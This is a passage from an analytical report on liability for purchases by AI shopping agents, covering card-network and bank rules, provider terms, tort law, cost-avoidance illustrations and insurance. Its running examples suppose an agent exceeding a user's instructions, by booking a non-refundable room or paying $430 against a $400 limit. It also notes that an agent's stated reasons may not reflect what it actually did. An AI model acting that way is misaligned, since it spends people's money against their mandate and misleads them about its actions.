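Many agent payments will fail before anyone can dispute them. European banks must usually verify a customer in two independent ways, such as her phone and her fingerprint, and link her approval of an online payment to its amount and payee. This check, called strong customer authentication, works well when a user approves each order herself. But FBT Gibbons explains that if an agent tries to pay for a room at 3 a.m., the bank's software detects a data-centre address and no human typing, and sends a security code that the agent cannot receive, so the payment times out. Visa claims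 that its passkeys solve this by linking every agent payment to a verified user and her explicit instruction. But a passkey, like a signed mandate, can't prove that the agent followed the instruction.

British credit card issuers also share liability if a merchant breaks its contract or misdescribes something that costs more than £100 and up to £30,000. The hotel did neither, so this right doesn't apply to it, but it would help if a merchant had misled the agent.

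The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might borrow from Britain's rules on bank transfers that people are tricked into making. The sending bank must refund most victims, up to £85,000, and the receiving bank covers half of the refund. This model suits cases where a criminal has manipulated an agent, but is a poor fit for purchases the agent simply misjudged. If an agent booked the wrong hotel room and the guest got back £380, the hotel's bank would owe £190 even though the hotel had made an honest sale.

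The EU is replacing its payment rules. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. Among other changes, it would require banks to refund customers deceived by fraudsters posing as the bank. Banks will have more than a year after formal adoption to make the transition, so PSD2 still governs what agents buy in late 2026. The law firm Ashurst describes the framework in both the EU and the UK as lagging behind the technology. Lawyers and companies at Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) also discussed whether existing payment law can adapt or has structural gaps.

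### Visa and Mastercard

Card networks have their own dispute rules, which cover both debit and credit cards and sometimes give customers more protection than the law does. Visa's Jack Forestell told the Los Angeles Times that disputes over agents will depend, as other disputes do, on whether the consumer really intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly (*Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping*, 2026). In the hotel case, the merchant processed the purchase correctly, but it was not quite what the consumer intended.

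Visa also has rules written specifically for agents. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the first framework to 18 April. According to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) by Chargeflow, a company that fights chargebacks for merchants, rule 4.1.23.10 of the 24 October edition makes the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as if she had made the payment herself. The software company TinyFish describes the rules similarly in its newsletter.

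Chargeflow reports that the same rules require an agent to buy only within criteria the cardholder has set. In the breached-limit case, the provider therefore breaks Visa's rules by paying $430, but the cardholder is still responsible for the payment. Visa can expel the provider from its program, but that doesn't return the cardholder's money.

The hotel case is less certain. If the rule works as Chargeflow describes, the guest can hardly claim fraud, but she can still complain that the room was not as described. Chargeflow expects the merchant to lose such a dispute unless it shows that the order matched both the listing and the cardholder's mandate. The non-refundable room matched the listing but may not have matched her mandate, which the hotel may never have seen. Visa has reportedly set no special procedure for disputes about agents, so each issuer has to decide how much weight to give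 the mandate.

If a thief takes over a registered agent, the cardholder keeps the protection that federal law gives against theft. Read literally, the rule's phrase "anything the provider does" might include the thief's purchases, but Visa's rules are agreements among the companies in its network and can't take away that protection.

When the user gets her money back after a theft, either the merchant or the issuer pays. If the thief typed her card number into the hotel's checkout page, the hotel normally bears the loss. If the payment used a token from a card network's agent program and passed the program's authentication, the issuer typically bears it. Hotels therefore have a financial reason to prefer registered agents to unknown ones.

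FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public processing rules don't mention agents, which Mastercard handles through programs such as Agent Pay. The rules divide payments into those that a cardholder starts and those that a merchant starts later with the cardholder's earlier permission. When an agent picks and pays a hotel the user has never dealt with, the payment fits neither category, so banks have to infer the outcome of a dispute from rules that Mastercard wrote for people.

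Chargeflow reports that the terms of ChatGPT Wallet allow OpenAI to share its records of a purchase, but that OpenAI neither decides nor pays for refunds and chargebacks unless the law requires it. The terms also require the wallet to ask the user again if an important detail of the order changes after she approves it.

### American Express's promise to cover mistakes

American Express is the exception, because it has promised to pay for some misjudged purchases itself. In April 2026 it announced a forthcoming benefit called Agent Purchase Protection. The company's *The next generation of commerce* limits the benefit to U.S. credit cards that American Express issues itself. The agent must be registered, and it must have sent American Express a record, authenticated by the cardholder, of what she wanted. A mistake qualifies if the purchase deviates from that record. The cardholder must first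 try to return the purchase if possible. The protection can then cover the full price and other reasonable costs that the mistake caused directly.

The hotel guest would have a strong claim if her record said "refundable, under $400", because American Express could easily check "refundable" against the hotel's terms. The $430 payment would qualify just as easily because it exceeds the limit. But if the agent drafted the record and left out "refundable", as it could with an AP2 mandate, she would have no claim for the $380 room.

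Vague requests are also risky. Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* illustrates the protection with a user who asks for a "quiet hotel room under $250" and gets one beside a busy street. But under its terms, American Express may reject claims based on subjective words such as "best" or "really nice", and "quiet" may or may not count as subjective. Asking for a room that faces the courtyard would be safer.

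American Express can change these terms or suspend agent purchases at any time. Chargeflow notes that the announcement doesn't explain how American Express will treat merchants, so it isn't clear whether the company will absorb the cost of a mistake or try to recover some of it from the hotel.

### What banks, merchants and consumer advocates want

Banks mostly want regulators to wait before writing new rules. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, published a white paper on agent payments after a symposium in late 2025. According to Loyd, in *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI, Consumer Payments*, the paper examines possible gaps in both federal acts but doesn't call for immediate new regulation. The association has separately urged Congress to apply existing financial rules to companies that aren't banks, which would include many agent providers.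 The British trade body UK Finance (2025) opposes premature rules or guidance. Where customers already bear the losses from their agents' mistakes, delay suits banks more than customers. Yet the association itself argues that people adopted electronic payments only because clear rules gave them confidence.

Merchants worry about disputes they can't defend. In the United States and several other regions, Visa penalizes merchants that have at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month if these reach 1.5% of their online card sales. Chargeflow, a company that handles disputes, uses invented figures to show how agents could push a shop past 1.5%. If agents place a fifth of the shop's orders, and 6% of those lead to disputes compared with 0.6% of ordinary orders, the overall rate is 1.68%. Chargebacks911, which also handles disputes, wants merchants and banks to record what an agent may do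 when the user delegates the task, instead of reconstructing it afterwards. It sells software for keeping such records, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*.

Consumer advocates attended the bankers' symposium, but its confidentiality rules prevent anyone from attributing particular demands to them. Groups such as the National Consumer Law Center have long campaigned for banks to refund people whom criminals trick into making payments. That reform would help users whose agents were manipulated, but not those whose agents made a mistake without being manipulated.

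Officials have mostly asked questions so far. In August 2025, the CFPB began reconsidering who may access a consumer's financial data on her behalf and whether that representative should owe her a fiduciary duty. FBT Gibbons notes that the answer could determine which AI companies may run shopping agents, but wouldn't settle who pays for a bad purchase. In June, Representative Bill Foster raised the lack of legal certainty about agents' payments, according to Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

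PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports the clearest demand that AI providers bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. A New York enforcement attorney made it in November at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. No payment rule described here requires providers to bear these losses.

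### The loss in each case

The table assumes that the user reports a theft promptly and that nobody has sued the agent's provider. "User" means the funder, whose money the agent spent.

| Payment method | Non-refundable room, $380 | Thief books a room, $380 | Agent pays $430 against a $400 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US debit card | User, unless a network dispute succeeds | Issuer or merchant; user at most $50, often nothing | User, unless she had already told the bank to stop the agent |
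| US credit card | Probably the user; the merchant if her dispute succeeds | Issuer or merchant; user at most $50, usually nothing | Probably the user |
| American Express with agent protection | American Express, if the recorded intent included "refundable" | Same as other US credit cards | American Express, if the recorded intent included the limit |
| Business transfer in the US | The company | The company, if the bank followed the agreed procedure | The company, unless the bank ignored a written limit |
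| Stablecoin through x402 | User | User | User |
| EU or UK card | User | Issuer or merchant; user at most €50 or £35, unless grossly negligent | Issuer, if the limit was part of the consent agreed with it; otherwise probably the user |

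## When the agent's provider should pay

A hotel guest whose agent ignored the word "refundable" will probably not get her $380 back through the payment system unless her issuer sides with her or American Express covers the mistake. Otherwise, she would have to seek the money from the company that supplied the agent. Lawyers writing on Mondaq consider the law on such claims unresolved and expect the outcome to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

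### The terms she accepted

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on the day ChatGPT Wallet launched, make the user responsible for what her dot does and for "transactions made on your behalf". She must set clear instructions and appropriate limits, review the dot's actions, monitor her accounts, and promptly report any error she finds to her bank or payment provider. The hotel guest would therefore have to go back to the bank, which considers the payment authorized.

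OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual customers outside Europe, add that the service comes "as is" and that users rely on its output at their sole risk. They exclude indirect and consequential losses and cap liability for other losses at the greater of $100 or the fees the user paid in the previous 12 months. A guest on a free plan could recover at most $100 of her $380, and someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover up to $240. If an agent bought the wrong $15 travel permit and its user missed a $3,000 trip, OpenAI would probably call the trip a consequential loss and owe nothing for it.

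These limits apply only as far as the law permits, and California law, which governs the contract, doesn't let a company exempt itself from liability for its own fraud. Disputes go to arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening her account, but she may always bring an individual claim in a small claims court. That is the sensible choice for $380, since she needs no lawyer there. OpenAI's ban on class actions matters more than the arbitration clause, because if 10,000 users each lost $380, they would lose $3.8 million in total, but few would spend a day in court to recover their own $380.

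Businesses are treated no better. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes the updated commercial terms of one of the biggest AI companies, which make the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

### Negligence and defective products

In a negligence claim, the guest would argue that the provider released an agent it knew, or should have known, would make this kind of mistake, and left out a reasonable safeguard. Shimizu and colleagues' tests with non-refundable rooms would be decent evidence that the provider should have foreseen the mistake. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which warns that what counts as reasonable care today may look like negligence once industry standards are settled.

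Under a California law called AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care.

The guest's main difficulty is that she lost only money. American courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties who have a contract, because they expect the contract to determine who bears the loss. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the California Supreme Court applied this rule against a homeowner who said his bank had carelessly handled his request to modify a loan. Under the guest's contract with the provider, she bears the loss.

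The same rule limits product liability claims, because American courts generally restrict a buyer to contract claims when a product merely disappoints her. *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (Hill, 2026) reports that a senior New York enforcement attorney suggested consumers could bring product liability claims when agents mishandle their money, and cautioned that terms of service might not fully protect the makers. Courts have begun to accept that AI software can be a product. Dickinson Wright cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed, but that case concerned a teenager's death rather than financial loss.

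Europe's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, doesn't help her either. It expressly treats software as a product, so an agent counts as one. But people can claim compensation only for death, injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, plus the financial losses that follow from these. The €380 spent on a useless room is pure economic loss, which the recitals list among the harms that don't create liability by themselves.

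The directive would matter if a misjudged purchase hurt someone. Suppose a user tells her agent that she is allergic to nuts, but it orders an almond cake and she ends up in hospital after eating it. If a court found the agent defective, the provider might have to pay for her treatment and lost wages.

### What *Mobley v. Workday* adds

A human travel agent who ignored a client's request for a refundable booking would owe the client compensation, because an agent in the legal sense must follow instructions and take reasonable care. The guest would want a court to treat the provider like that travel agent. Her lawyer would cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which job applicants are suing a software supplier as the employers' agent.

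Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected for all of them. In July 2024 a judge let part of his discrimination case against Workday proceed. Mobley had alleged that the software took part in deciding whom to reject, instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria. The ruling suggests that a supplier can't always escape responsibility by calling its product a tool. A shopping agent that picks one hotel out of forty also takes part in a decision.

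*Mobley* suggests much less about the $380. The judge was deciding whether Mobley could continue his case, so she assumed his allegations were true. She was also interpreting discrimination statutes that define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and no such statute covers hotel bookings. Most importantly, Mobley was not a party to the contract between Workday and its customers, whereas the hotel guest is the provider's customer. Her counterpart in *Mobley* is an employer who bought the software, and no employer was suing Workday for choosing badly.

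Her lawyer could point out that OpenAI's terms describe dots as acting "on your behalf", which is how people describe an agent. OpenAI could reply that the dot, not OpenAI, acts on her behalf, and that she agreed to answer for what it does. Even if a judge found that an agency existed, the parties to an agency can by contract limit many of the duties it creates.

### Misleading promises

Consumer-protection law is more useful to her because it covers ordinary financial loss. If a provider advertises that its agent "never books anything non-refundable without asking" and the agent does so anyway, the guest can claim that the advertisement deceived her, and many American states let consumers sue for that. Her claim is much weaker if the provider promised little and warned of mistakes.

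State officials can bring such cases too, and a customer's agreement to arbitrate doesn't stop them. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and wants a court to stop it from advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable, according to Dickinson Wright. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026). On 3 December the state's top banking regulator opened an inquiry into AI agents in consumer finance and signaled that new safeguards might follow (Hill, *NY Probes Risks Of Agentic AI Use In Consumer Finance*, 2026). An official can seek money for thousands of customers with small losses, who can't sue together because of the ban on class actions.

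New York legislators have considered a bill that would go further. As described in Shore News Network's *New York wants to hold chat bot companies liable for bad information*, it would stop companies from disclaiming responsibility when their chatbots mislead a user and cause financial loss, though a company could avoid liability by correcting the error and repairing the harm within 30 days. The bill is aimed at chatbots that stand in for a company's human representatives, so it fits a hotel chatbot that misstates the cancellation terms better than a guest's own agent that fails to take them into account.

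A British guest may have the best claim. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that sells a consumer a service must perform it with reasonable care and skill, and it can't remove that duty in its terms. She would still have to show that her subscription to the agent counts as a service and that a careful provider would have prevented the mistake.

### Who can prevent the mistake most cheaply

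Existing law gives the guest several weak claims and one or two decent ones, but the law could change. Wagman proposes that lawmakers or the industry settle in advance who pays for an agent's bad judgment, for example by asking who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this principle in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Whoever has to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it, so the law should make the party who can prevent it most cheaply pay. The aim is to minimize the combined cost of precautions and the accidents that still happen.

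The following illustration uses invented figures. An agent makes 10,000 hotel bookings for users who all asked for a refundable room. It gives 300 of them a non-refundable room, and 30 of those users later cancel and lose $380 each, or $11,400 in total. Three parties could do something about it:

- The users could each spend 30 seconds reading the terms before approving. At $40 an hour this costs $3,333, and they would catch half the mistakes.
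- The provider could run a check that compares each user's request with the cancellation terms. It costs 12 cents a booking, or $1,200, and catches 90%.
- The hotels could ask every guest who books through an agent to confirm the terms by email. This costs $1.50 a booking, or $15,000, and catches 80%.

The first column of the table adds the cost of each precaution to the losses that remain. The other two columns change the instruction but, for comparison, keep the loss without precautions at $11,400.

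| Who takes the precaution | User asked for "refundable" | User wanted a refundable room but didn't mention it | User wanted to be near her sister's home but didn't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $11,400 | $11,400 | $11,400 |
| User | $9,000 | $6,300 | $4,000 |
| Provider | $2,300 | $2,800 | $34,500 |
| Hotel | $17,300 | $17,300 | $17,300 |

The provider should pay when the instruction is clear. The provider's check could cost six times as much and still be a better precaution than having users read the terms. Adding the users' review to that check would cost $3,333 and save another $570, so users should be free to skip it.

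If users bear the loss instead, the provider saves $1,200 by leaving out the check. Customers are unlikely to punish it for this. Someone who books ten rooms a year would lose $380 this way about once in 33 years, which is too rare for most people to notice that one agent is better than another.

Ambiguity in a user's request affects who should pay, but not always in the provider's favor. In the second column, a user could add "refundable" to her request in five seconds, but only half of users think to do so. The provider knows from thousands of earlier bookings that cancellation terms cause trouble, so it can ask every user about them. The question takes each user 15 seconds and catches 90% of the problems. The provider should pay if it didn't ask, and the user should pay if it asked and she gave the wrong answer.

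In the third column, the user should bear the loss. The provider has no reason to suspect that she has a sister. To discover wishes like this one, it would have to ask every user perhaps 20 questions, which would take five minutes and annoy nearly all of them. The user can mention her sister in five seconds, and 70% of users with such a wish do mention it.

Many real disputes fall between the second and third columns. A legal article on Mondaq describes an agent that books a connecting flight with one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The ticket meets every condition the passenger set, but she will probably miss her second flight. She never said that the connection had to be possible because people don't normally think to say that. The provider should bear this loss because it can store minimum connection times once and use them for every customer.

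Hotels do poorly in all three columns because they can't see the instruction. But if a hotel's page hid the no-refund clause or described it unclearly, the hotel should pay, because correcting one page would cost far less than having every provider learn to interpret it.

The principle works better for writing general rules than for deciding individual disputes. A court can't calculate such a table for each $380 dispute, and the parties would exaggerate their own costs if it tried. A general rule needs only rough figures. A close result would still be a poor basis for one, but the provider's advantage in the first column is so large that the exact figures hardly matter.

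### Lessons from chip cards

Wagman's precedent is how card networks moved Americans from magnetic stripes to chips. Issuers had normally paid when a criminal used a counterfeit card in a shop. From October 2015, the loss shifted to the merchant's side if the customer's card had a chip and the shop's terminal could read only the stripe. If both sides had upgraded, the issuer still paid. Merchants could therefore avoid the loss by buying new terminals, and millions did.

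The shift resembles the first column of the table, since it put the loss on the party that had declined a known precaution. It also shows that an industry can reassign losses without waiting for a legislature. The payment data showed whether a terminal had read a chip, so nobody had to argue about what the merchant had understood. Assigning losses from agents' purchases is harder because card payment data doesn't show whether an agent understood its user.

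The networks could also impose the rule because issuers and merchants' banks had agreed to follow the networks' rules. An agent's provider may have no such contract, although Visa now requires providers to register. Chips also stopped counterfeiting only in shops, so criminals turned to using stolen card numbers online. Similarly, if providers had to pay only when their agents ignored refund terms, they would have less reason to improve how the agents choose a neighborhood.

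A version of the shift could still work for conditions that software can check. Suppose the networks defined a standard field for the cancellation deadline. A hotel that left the field empty or filled it in wrongly would pay for the resulting mistakes. If the hotel filled it in correctly but the agent's booking contradicted the user's recorded request, the provider would pay. If the agent had asked the user about cancellation and she had chosen the cheaper rate, she would pay. These rules would settle who pays for the $380 booking in seconds, but they wouldn't help someone who had asked for a quiet room, which software can't check.

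Wagman doubts that the industry will write such a rule by itself. Private standards are good at payment details because everyone gains when systems work together, but on liability "every party at the table would prefer the loss to land somewhere else".

### User, provider or merchant

The arguments for making the user pay for a purchase she didn't want are weak when she stated her wish plainly, because she has done her part and can't retrain the model. They are good arguments when she left the wish unspoken, since she chose to delegate and knows her own plans. She also benefits when the agent saves her an hour, decides how much discretion to give it, and can use an approval screen if she wants more protection. If providers had to pay, careful users would subsidize careless ones through higher subscription prices.

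The New York enforcement attorney wants the provider to pay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued more broadly to a House committee in September that the best guarantee of safety is to hold AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. A provider sees the same mistake across thousands of customers and can fix it for all of them at once. It can also spread the cost. In the illustration, the check and the remaining losses total 23 cents a booking.

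Providers can seriously object that they would protect themselves by making agents timid. If a provider pays for every bad purchase but earns nothing extra from a good one, it will have the agent ask about everything, and users will approve without reading. Limiting liability to breaches of recorded instructions and to predictable omissions avoids much of this, because the provider can have the agent check a purchase instead of asking the user about it. The rule doesn't help someone who runs a free open model on her own computer, because in practice she has no provider to collect from. She has to accept the risk as the operator.

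Merchants often pay now because chargebacks usually fall on them. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* also make the seller, not the payment company, responsible for returns and most refunds. This makes some sense, because a merchant can often undo a sale more cheaply than anyone else can absorb it. If a hotel guest cancels three weeks ahead, the hotel may resell the room, and if it also kept her $380 it would be paid twice for one night. But if she cancels at 6 p.m. on the day of her stay, the room goes empty and the hotel loses money despite having done nothing wrong. If hotels had to cover such losses, they would charge agents more or turn them away. According to a legal article on Mondaq, large merchants can shift the risk to the agent's provider by contract, but smaller ones seldom have the bargaining power.

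It therefore makes sense to separate undoing the sale from paying for the loss. The hotel should try to resell the room, as a human guest might ask it to, and the provider should owe only what the hotel can't recover.

### Proving what she asked for

None of these rules helps the guest if she can't prove she said "refundable". FBT Gibbons expects disputes like hers to depend heavily on evidence, and lists five records that would decide most of them. Each participant tends to hold only part of the evidence.

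| Record | Who is likely to hold it for the hotel booking |
|---|---|
| The user's instruction | The provider |
| The agent's settings and limits at the moment of purchase | The provider, and the wallet if it enforces limits |
| How the agent reached its decision | The provider |
| The terms the merchant displayed at that moment | The hotel, and the provider if the agent saved the page |
| The payment authorization | The issuer |

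The provider is likely to hold three of the five records, and the user is suing the provider. A company that expects to pay when its logs show a mistake has a reason to keep poor logs. Missing records should therefore count against whoever should have kept them. If the provider can't produce the instruction, the court should accept the user's account of it unless there is good reason to doubt her. Europe's directive has a similar rule for the harms it covers. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective.

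An approval record like those from ChatGPT Wallet would help the provider if the approval screen displayed "non-refundable", but not if it displayed only the hotel's name and the price. The agent's explanation of its choice deserves the least weight, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with what it did. A saved copy of the hotel's page and the list of rooms the agent compared would be better evidence.

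FBT Gibbons identifies two other things that tend to determine who bears the loss. They are who controlled the design of the delegation, such as the thresholds below which an agent buys without asking for approval, and whether the merchant reasonably relied on the order. A provider that turns off approval for purchases under $500 has made a decision about risk, even if its designers thought they were only making checkout faster.

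### Careless users and insured mistakes

If the provider refunds every bad purchase in full, the user has no reason to spend five seconds mentioning her sister, and she may describe an ordinary change of mind as the agent's mistake. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers commonly reduce it by leaving the customer with part of each loss.

The user's share of the loss can be small. In the illustration's third column, mentioning the sister costs a user about 6 cents of her time and reduces her expected loss by 80 cents. This is worthwhile for her if she bears at least 7% of the loss, or about $27 of the $380. A $30 deductible would therefore be enough to encourage clear instructions, at least from users who think about the possible loss. She should also have to report the mistake promptly, while the hotel can still resell the room. A deductible does less to prevent invented complaints,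 which only the recorded instruction can expose.

A provider could offer this protection without waiting for a law. FBT Gibbons suggests that some may accept capped liability for their agents' errors to win customers' trust, and American Express has already promised something similar to its cardholders. Alternatively, providers, merchants and card networks could each contribute a few cents per purchase to a shared fund, which would pay users quickly and avoid disputes over sums like $380. Each provider's contribution would have to rise with its record of mistakes, because a uniform rate would give the provider with the worst agent no reason to improve it.

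Wagman argues that clear rules would also create an insurance market, because insurers can price a risk once they know who bears it. So far, some insurers have moved toward covering AI and others away from it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions make little difference to the hotel guest, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage and would not have paid for her room anyway. A technology errors and omissions policy is more relevant to a provider, since it pays when a product's failure costs customers money. Some insurers have sought to exclude AI from these policies too.

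Others sell cover for AI that performs badly. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered such insurance since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when a model performs worse than expected. These products are for businesses, and a deductible of even $10,000 would exclude a claim over any one hotel booking. A provider would have to pay the ordinary $380 claims itself and insure against a faulty update that makes its agent misread cancellation terms for thousands of guests at once.
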